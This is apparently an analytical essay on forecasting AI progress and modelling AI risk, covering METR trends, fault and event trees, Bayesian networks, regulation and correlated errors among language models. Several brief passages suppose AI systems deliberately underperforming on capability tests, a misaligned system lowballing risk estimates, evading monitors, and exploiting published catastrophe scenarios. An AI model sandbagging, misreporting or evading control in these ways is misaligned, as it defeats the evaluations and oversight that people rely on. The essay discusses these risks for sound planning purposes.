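Outside the laboratories, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). A bottleneck in the rest of the work could produce that gap. If coding makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30 per cent. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56 per cent. Slow adoption explains the gap less well, because these programmers were already using AI, but it may explain why downloads didn't keep up with releases.

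None of this settles whether λ exceeds β. Progress in Kwa's model also speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, although the model's exponents rule out acceleration from software alone. Both structures could produce a jump from 1 to 1.7 while automation spreads, and they diverge only later.

If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about sevenfold a year, from 12 hours in February 2026 to roughly 83 hours in February 2027. METR has added longer tasks to follow this growth, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The trend mostly covers work that a computer can check. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue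 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If the feedback loop is strong, Anthropic's speed-up should keep rising through 2027, even in months when its computing power hardly grows. If computing power is the bottleneck, the speed-up should level off unless more chips arrive, and the companies with the most computing power for experiments should pull ahead. Tadepalli already considers this computing power a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In either case, AI could still spread slowly through the economy, and then sales, staffing and output in most industries should change over years, however fast the benchmarks rise.

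A planner should therefore watch how progress responds when computing power and AI labour grow at different rates. Applying METR's method to Google DeepMind would help more than extrapolating again from Anthropic's figures, because it could show whether the two companies really differ or have only measured different things.

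## Can scenarios be turned into estimates of risk?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI will be able to do certain things, but not how much harm will follow. To estimate harm, an analyst can break a scenario into steps and put a number on each. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that most work on AI risk separates building scenarios from quantifying risk. Without a scenario, analysts tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, such as test scores. They also need numbers to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. Combining the numbers for each step is easy, but the result depends heavily on how the steps affect one another and on which scenarios the analysts left out.

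### Chains of events

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step in the chain does. For example, if a harm requires three independent steps, with chances of success of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6 per cent.

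But the steps may have a common cause, such as how capable the AI systems are. Suppose that half the time the systems are strong and the chances of the three steps are 50, 35 and 18 per cent, and half the time they are weak and the chances are 10, 5 and 2 per cent. The averages are still 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so an analyst who checked each step separately would notice nothing wrong. But the chance of all three steps happening is 3.15 per cent with strong systems and 0.01 per cent with weak ones. That averages about 1.6 per cent, more than two and a half times the 0.6 per cent found by multiplying the averages.

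The analyst can still multiply, but experts should estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded, rather than how likely it is in general. In the example, if the first step succeeds, the chance that the systems are strong rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and the second step then has a 30 per cent chance. If both succeed, the third has a chance of about 17.6 per cent. Multiplying these two figures by the first step's 30 per cent gives the correct 1.6 per cent.

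Murray and colleagues ask for estimates of this kind, but many others don't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a September paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at one step of a scenario is usually good at others. One reason is the effort involved, since a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45.

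A common cause also links the outcomes of successive attempts. With 50 independent attempts a year, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 26 per cent. If the systems are instead strong or weak for a whole year, that chance is about 80 per cent in a strong year and 0.5 per cent in a weak one. When the two kinds of year are equally likely, the average is 40 per cent, but a planner who prepares for that average will be unprepared in every strong year.

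Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the chain. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether an attacker would get into a network at all, can allow for routes that nobody has listed. If the analyst splits that question into specific routes, the estimate leaves out any that aren't listed.

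### Trees and networks

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. Suppose an AI system acts outside its instructions. A monitor detects this nine times in ten, and an operator who gets an alert stops the system in time eight times in ten. The tree has three endings: the system is stopped (72 per cent), the operator is too late (18 per cent), or the monitor misses the problem (10 per cent). Harm follows in the last two, so the chance of harm is 28 per cent.

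A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. It joins causes with AND if the harm needs all of them, or with OR if any one is enough. Here either failure is enough, so the chance of harm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, again 28 per cent. The event tree is more useful for seeing how an incident might unfold, and the fault tree for finding which failures to prevent. According to the workshop paper, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to use both on a large scale.

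Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail, but a list of the ways AI might cause harm is probably incomplete. Analysts can allow for unlisted causes by adding a "leak" term. A 5 per cent leak raises the 28 per cent above to about 32 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters but set it to zero for simplicity, which in effect assumes that no other route exists.

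A Bayesian network can represent the common cause that a simple tree leaves out. It has an arrow from each factor to whatever that factor directly influences, and a table of each factor's probabilities for every combination of its influences. In the three-step example, arrows would run from the strength of AI systems to all three steps. The network also updates when evidence arrives. If the first step is known to have happened, the chance of the full chain rises from 1.6 to 5.3 per cent. The calculation also works backwards from effects to causes, so if all three steps are known to have happened, the systems were almost certainly strong.

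These tables grow quickly. A factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them by judgement. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Analysts can add a separate copy of the network for each time period, but that multiplies the number of estimates.

### One scenario or one threshold

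Murray and colleagues start from scenarios. For cybercrime, their main example, they combine types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, then choose a small, varied set of plausible ones. For each one they estimate the risk without AI, mostly from past incidents. Experts then judge how each number would change if an AI system could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time. The result might be the chance that one kind of attack causes more than a billion dollars of damage in a year.

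This takes a lot of expert time. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the type of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to several scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, and language models playing experts made them for the others.

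*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out eight months before the workshop paper, starts from the decision a developer or regulator has to make. AI companies' safety frameworks set out when a system needs extra safeguards, but the ones the team reviewed relied on words like "meaningful" and "significant" and treated each limit as yes-or-no. The team proposes a Bayesian network that combines AI abilities, attackers' behaviour and defences to estimate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Developers and regulators could use it to find which ability, if it improved unexpectedly, would bring the risk closest to the limit, or which defence would reduce the risk most. The paper explains how to build such a network and works through an example of AI-assisted phishing, but doesn't set a definitive threshold.

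The two methods overlap, because Murray and colleagues also join their steps in a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to repeated random draws partly because such draws usually need historical data. Murray and colleagues avoid that problem by drawing from experts' ranges, although their results are then only as good as the experts' judgment. In practice, the first method is used to estimate the damage from a particular kind of attack, while the second is used to estimate whether the threat as a whole has become unacceptable.

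Both depend on tests of what AI systems can do. If testers don't try hard enough, or a system deliberately does badly, the tests will understate its abilities and every risk estimate based on them will be too low. Murray and colleagues' risk models don't yet include this possibility, but they expect it would matter more than any other input. Comparing their results with those from a threshold network would not reveal the problem if both used the same tests.

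### The workshop's case for several risk models

The 22 experts increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several risk models instead of one. A network designed to show whether a system has crossed a limit may be poor at identifying which safeguard works best. When risk models with different structures give different results, comparing them can also reveal which assumptions matter most. The lead authors behind both methods above also co-wrote the paper, so its favourable view of those methods is not an outside assessment.

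The workshop paper suggests that agreement on rankings may be more useful for decisions than accurate totals. Suppose expected losses are $10 million a year in one risk model and $200 million in another. Measures A, B and C would save $6 million, $3 million and $1 million in the first model, and $110 million, $50 million and $10 million in the second. The totals differ twentyfold, but if the measures cost the same, a planner who can afford only one should choose A under either model. The epidemic modellers in Shea's study similarly agreed more about which policy was best than about how many people would fall ill.

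A shared ranking still leaves some decisions open. At $20 million a year, A is worth buying only if the second risk model is roughly right. A regulator deciding whether a risk exceeds a legal limit needs to know the total risk, which a ranking does not provide. If both risk models omit the same route to harm, both will undervalue the measures that would block it.

The paper also recommends considering Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to weight models by past performance. But the paper explains elsewhere that catastrophic AI risk has no record of outcomes from which to set the weights.

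Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about which risk model is more accurate. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent while the other puts it at 0.1 per cent. After ten years without a catastrophe, their weights are still 48 and 52 per cent. A catastrophe in the next year would raise the first model's weight to about 90 per cent, but too late for the estimate to serve its main purpose. Until the models' predictions can be scored, it is more honest to take a plain average or show the results side by side.

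Analysts can test parts of a risk model sooner. An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps at one step by comparing people who attempt a task with the system and people who attempt it without. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies, and they also propose comparing predicted rises in damage with yearly figures. These tests can correct a model's estimates, but they can't reveal a chain of events that nobody modelled.

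For that reason, the workshop paper warns that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge they gave up breadth to describe each scenario in enough detail. They also say their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the spread of outcomes. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, which nobody can check yet. Even so, a low total from a few scenarios is poor evidence that a system is safe.

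### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding missing scenarios and estimating their risk. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group, and may assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, where someone can estimate its likelihood and cost.

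Under the proposal, an agency would write accounts of AI catastrophes and send them to insurance underwriters, who would estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the results to a running total, publish the total and write another scenario. It would stop when another round was likely to cost more than it was worth. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme sends them a detailed account of a fictional attack, and they estimate what it would cost them.

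If an imagined event happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, it adds λξ to expected yearly losses. Someone who doesn't write scenarios still has a probability π of thinking of the event, so on average they leave (1 − π)λξ out of their estimate. For an event expected once in 200 years with a loss of $10 billion, λξ is $50 million a year. If π is 30 per cent, they leave out an average of $35 million a year.

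This supports speculation less than it seems to. The formula measures the omission against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, and the paper assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate losses from strange new disasters, each added scenario could make the total less accurate.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work separately, mainly because a person who has spent weeks making a disaster detailed and coherent is badly placed to decide that it will almost certainly never happen. An underwriter who had no part in writing it can be more sceptical. In the paper's mathematics, the benefit comes from assuming that underwriters make smaller errors about how often a disaster will happen as the imagined disaster gets bigger. That may be true of insurers with long experience of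 hurricanes, but no one has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. The paper also considers the case where underwriters are as anxious as the writers and their estimates could lead to an unnecessary ban.

Murray's method keeps the roles less separate. The team that builds a scenario also proposes the numbers for the risk without AI, which an outside expert then reviews. The expert could easily stay too close to those numbers. To test this, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer catching planted errors doesn't show that reviewers would catch the team's own mistakes. It would be safer to give estimators the facts the team gathered but withhold the team's numbers until the estimators had committed to their own.

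Keeping the roles separate doesn't help with events that the writers never imagine. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams and auditing how they come up with scenarios, but expect that some catastrophes will still go unimagined. They also worry that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because criminals could learn from them and a misaligned AI system could use them to choose actions that nobody had prepared for. Some scenarios might have to stay secret, but then fewer outsiders could criticise them.

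### How many scenarios are missing?

Two teams that work independently can estimate how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it found half of all scenarios, its 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have listed 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program.

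The estimate assumes that one team finding a scenario doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. People who have read the same books and reports will tend to think of the same futures, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total smaller. Suppose eight of the ten scenarios on both lists were so well known that both teams were bound to include them. Of the less obvious scenarios, the first team listed 12, the second listed seven, and only two were on both lists. That implies 12 × 7 / 2 = 42 less obvious scenarios, or 50 in all. The estimated number missing from both lists rises from five to 25, although neither list has changed. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes because some problems were hard for nearly everyone.

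The estimate can also be too high, for instance if the teams agree beforehand to cover different subjects. Small changes in the overlap also affect it. With eight scenarios in common instead of ten, the estimated total would be 37.5. Somebody also has to decide when two scenarios are the same. If "AI-assisted cyberattack" counts as one scenario, the lists will overlap far more than if attacks on banks and hospitals count separately.

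A planner could use the result to set the leak term instead of leaving it at zero. If five of 30 scenarios are missing and they carry as much risk on average as the listed ones, the total should rise by a fifth. If 25 of 50 are missing, it should double. But missing scenarios may be less likely than the famous ones, or more dangerous because nobody has prepared for them. Counting scenarios doesn't show which is true, and comparing lists can't count futures that neither team could imagine. The calculation is still worth doing because it takes little work. A small overlap indicates that coverage is poor, while a large one is reassuring only if the teams think differently.

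### What the law requires

Developers of the most advanced AI systems who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to modelling and estimating "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that such systems could cause. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's safety chapter, says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". According to the workshop paper, the code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling, and experts don't agree on it. Signing the code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, which the European Commission could begin enforcing against them on 2 August 2026.

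According to the workshop paper, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish their assessments and the safeguards tied to them. Like the European code, the law largely leaves the choice of method to the developer.

Aviation rules are much more specific. Murray and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators could set a similar number for AI, but Jackson and colleagues stress that what counts as intolerable risk is a choice for society, not a statistical result. Most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in whether a company takes it.

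Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. For the comparison to be fair, the auditors would have to check the models' scenarios and assumptions as well as the arithmetic. Otherwise, a developer that modelled five scenarios, treated their steps as independent and made no allowance for routes to harm it had missed could report a much lower risk than a more careful competitor with an equally dangerous system.

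## Can language models serve as independent forecasters and scenario writers?

A planner who lacks a second team of experts could ask several language models instead. They are fast and cheap, and the best now forecast about as well as highly skilled people on some tests. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when rival companies built them, so asking five models usually yields far fewer than five independent opinions. These shared mistakes also limit how useful the models are for writing scenarios and for replacing experts in risk estimates.

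### Cheap forecasts with strong scores

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) obtained about 1,700 forecasts from three language models for $20 to $30. That is less than two cents per forecast, far below the price of any human panel.

Language models' forecasting accuracy has improved quickly. ForecastBench asks AI systems and people about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no system can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional track records. The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, and according to its *AI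 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, they probably had by July 2026.

The human forecasts in that comparison are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made them in a single round in 2024. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus were still ahead of individual AI systems in August 2026.

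High scores are also weak evidence of independence. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested scored worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. A system that copies the price and adjusts it slightly can score very well, but a planner who already has the price learns almost nothing from the system's forecasts.

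### How often they err together

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. By the formula for the effective number of models, these three count as about 1.2 independent models.

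These language models are now old, and Spiro used only one prompt. The models' training data may also have included some of the answers. All three models were very confident and right on 27 per cent of the questions, but leaving those questions out raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

The measure causes a bigger problem, because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Suppose the best possible forecast for each question is 20 per cent, and two forecasters typically miss it by ten percentage points in unrelated directions. The outcomes add 0.16 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, while the forecaster's deviations from the best forecast add only 0.01. The two forecasters' errors therefore have a correlation of 0.94, even though their deviations are unrelated. The range for people comes from different questions, so the gap between people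 and language models may be smaller than it looks.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* tested newer systems on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a smaller language model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every permitted way of combining five forecasts. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 ranked third on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

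Language models also make many of the same errors on questions with fixed answers, where surprising outcomes are not a problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

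Voting may not help much when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent.

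Correlations between pairs of systems can also fail to show how often every system is wrong at once, which is the failure a risk planner cares about most. Three systems that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, might all fail together on a quarter of questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found both patterns in real tests. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 language models failed on 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times the share estimated from pairs of models. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

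### More capable and more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good systems will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent systems of the same accuracy would choose the same option. If two systems are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, they should agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65 per cent. If they agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, which is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each system gives to every option.

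Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on other tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. This rate was higher for more accurate pairs, and only about two percentage points higher for pairs from the same company.

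*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) extends this from answers to actions. The researchers had seven language models trade in 64 simulated market situations. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Capable models from different companies behaved more alike than weak ones from the same company. General capability predicted how similar a pair was, while sharing a company did not, but the second result is weak because only a handful of the 21 pairs shared a company.

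The effect of adding language models to the market depended on what the traders read. When the information was accurate, prices moved closer to true values. In another experiment, every trader received the same commentary each round, claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. A planner who gives five language models the same flawed briefing could similarly get five matching forecasts.

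Using models from different companies or families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 language models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the judgements another way.

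A more accurate system can be a better addition than one whose errors are more independent. If two systems each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20 per cent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering p to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

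### Why they agree

The most obvious explanation is that developers train language models on much of the same text, which also contains people's mistakes. Before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points on average, and Spiro's language models did the same. Across five topics, the forecasters' and models' biases had a correlation of 0.87. But only 16 technology questions came from that period, so a few surprising outcomes could have produced much of the match.

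Similar fine-tuning may also make language models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly in models trained to follow instructions. Ross and colleagues suggest that training models to give answers people prefer may lead them all to respond in the same style.

Convergence on the truth could explain why capable models give the same right answers, but not why they choose the same wrong one. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that could mislead many models, much as many of Knight and Leveson's programmers mishandled certain inputs. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main cause. No one has yet established how much each cause contributes. This matters for planners because different training data would help with inherited mistakes but not with questions that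 mislead every model.

### Can they write different scenarios?

Scenarios can't be checked against correct answers, but the available evidence suggests that language models also lack variety when writing them. Kohli cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both within and between model families. They call this an "artificial hivemind". This is a serious weakness for scenario writing, because planners need the least help imagining the most familiar futures.

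One remedy is to have the model write each scenario without seeing the others. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, used this method to produce more than 1,000 situations for testing whether AI systems deceive or evade control. They reasoned that a language model shown earlier scenarios would write minor variations on them. A separate AI critic compared the wording and plot of each draft with those of scenarios already accepted. It looked for recurring devices, such as switched-off monitoring or a boss who orders something unethical, and sent back drafts that were too similar.

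Kumarage and colleagues present this as a design choice and don't measure how much variety it adds. Working blind prevents copying, but it doesn't make rare ideas more likely to appear. Suppose a language model produces one familiar story 40 per cent of the time and an unusual one 1 per cent of the time. Twenty blind drafts would contain about eight copies of the familiar story, and there is an 82 per cent chance that the unusual one wouldn't appear. It makes sense to start with blind drafts, then list the causes they use and ask for scenarios that use none of them. A search program such as Polyscene could also look for less familiar scenarios.

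Professionals mostly use these tools to save time. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. About two thirds used AI in their work, and 63 per cent of those used it to develop scenarios. When asked about benefits, 39 per cent named speed and only 12 per cent named ideas or creativity. The most common complaint, from 30 per cent, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Some also used AI to look for blind spots in their own thinking, which is sensible because an unreliable source can still offer useful suggestions. The report proposes running different AI tools in parallel to check results. Because language models often share errors, this will catch a mistake made by one system much more reliably than one they share.

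### Simulated experts and the risk from AI

Having language models play experts is appealing because, as Jackson and colleagues note, collecting expert judgement takes a lot of time and money, needs an experienced facilitator, and is still open to bias. But the human panel in the cybercrime study described earlier covered only one scenario, so its answers can't show how accurate the simulated experts were on the others.

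A language model that learned from experts' writing may repeat their mistakes, so close agreement with human experts would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Asking both models and experts to predict the results of an uplift study before researchers run it would be more informative.

A panel of invented experts also looks more varied than it is. Ten characters played by one language model may disagree, but they all draw on the same training. Even if their errors were no more alike than those of Spiro's three systems, they would be worth only about 1.3 independent experts.

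Asking AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems is also circular. A language model that can't work out how a stronger system would carry out an attack will probably underestimate how much that system could help. A model may also have been trained on *AI 2027* and similar scenarios, so its estimate could just repeat them. A misaligned system might deliberately give low figures, and if copies of it played every expert, all the figures would be low.

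An AI reviewer may not catch blind spots it shares with the model it reviews. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to language models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kumarage and colleagues give each AI agent only part of the information so that none can manipulate the whole evaluation, but this doesn't help if all the agents overlook the same thing. Simulated experts are therefore best suited to writing first drafts and estimating quantities that someone can check. People should make the estimates that depend on whether AI systems can be trusted.

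### Mixtures that add independence

A planner can choose a more varied group of language models without knowing any right answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Responses with similar structure compress better as a pair. Models whose responses differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When groups of five models chosen for this difference voted, the majority answer was wrong about 10% less often than in equally capable groups. Differences in meaning alone did not reduce shared errors. Nobody has shown that this method works for long-range forecasts,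 but it takes little effort to try.

Giving each system different data to forecast from may help more. This would stop one bad dataset from distorting every forecast, though it wouldn't remove biases from training.

Combining a language model with a person can give more independence than combining two language models. Two equally accurate language models with an error correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.1 independent forecasters. A language model and an equally accurate person with a correlation of 0.3 would count as about 1.5. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the benefit also depends on how accurate each forecaster is. In Spiro's test, the Metaculus crowd was more accurate than the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161. With that gap, an equal mixture would have beaten the crowd alone only if their errors had a correlation below about 0.4. Newer systems are much closer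 to skilled people in accuracy, so combining the two is more worthwhile.

Human forecasters should commit to their forecasts before they see any from AI, because a panel whose members have all consulted the same chatbot may contain little more independent judgement than the chatbot alone. Spiro found no clear sign that language models had influenced Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's release, but the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

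Planners can also check for some shared errors before the outcome is known. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each language model separately. If two models accept both, they must share an error. A planner could ask each model for the chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030 and, in a fresh conversation, for the chance that it won't. If several models answer 70 and 60 per cent, they are all inconsistent, because the two chances should add up to 100 per cent. Answers of 70 and 30 per cent would pass the check, even if every model had overlooked the same obstacle.

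## Do scenarios improve judgement, and how have past ones fared?

People who recommend scenarios expect them to make planners less sure of one future and better at deciding. Few researchers have tested this. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments on managers' judgement, all of which used students as participants. There is more evidence on how past scenarios fared, but they are hard to score fairly.

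### Experiments on students

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students choose a business issue and forecast quantities that mattered to it, such as a profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. The study had no control group, so thinking about the question again might have had the same effect.

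In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none. The students then forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Those who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios instead of one did not reduce their confidence.

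Phadnis and colleagues call these results contradictory and suggest that the control group, or the students' familiarity with the task, explains the difference. But the experiments also measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek separated people's stated confidence from their uncertainty about the figure being estimated, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected that uncertainty. Someone could read two stories about Chicago, feel better informed, and still give a wide range. A planner should care more about the range, because a plan has to work across it. Neither result shows that people's ranges became more accurate, and widening a range helps only if it was too narrow to begin with.

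Another bias is framing, which makes people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might accept a plan that "saves 600 of 1,000 jobs" but reject one that "loses 400 of 1,000 jobs". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, so the second result may partly reflect that they liked the method.

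Reading one scenario can also distort how people judge another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast the demand for products and the level of a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. Their forecasts for one case changed if they had also read about the other, even though the two cases describe different worlds and should be judged separately. This is a problem for anyone who uses high and low scenarios to work out what each future would mean.

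### Experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people who make infrastructure decisions for a living. American transport agencies and an ocean port were considering what to build for the next 30 years, and invited executives, officials and other experts to one-day workshops. Each expert filled in a questionnaire beforehand and spent the morning on one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation. After lunch, the experts saw how the other groups had judged the same investments under different scenarios.

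At the port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements over the day, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

The changes tended to follow the scenario. When an expert changed a judgement after the morning session, the change was favourable 63 per cent of the time if the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and unfavourable 69 per cent of the time if the group had found it wasteful. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so the votes and the questionnaires partly record the same opinions. There was also no control group, and some answers would have changed even if the experts had only filled in the questionnaire twice.

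Experts changed only about 36 per cent of the judgements they had been most certain of, compared with 56 per cent of all judgements in one workshop and 71 per cent in the other. Part of this gap comes from the measure, since someone who is already certain can't become more so. But scenarios may also have the least effect on overconfident people, who need them most.

The most encouraging result came from a workshop in which 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and keeping their options open. After they had seen all the scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent. But the questionnaire identified the flexible options, and the experts' answers were not binding.

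The morning sessions also suggest that reading just one scenario is risky. Each expert received a randomly chosen scenario, yet their opinions shifted to fit it. A planner who reads only *AI 2027* may shift in the same way, regardless of how likely its story is.

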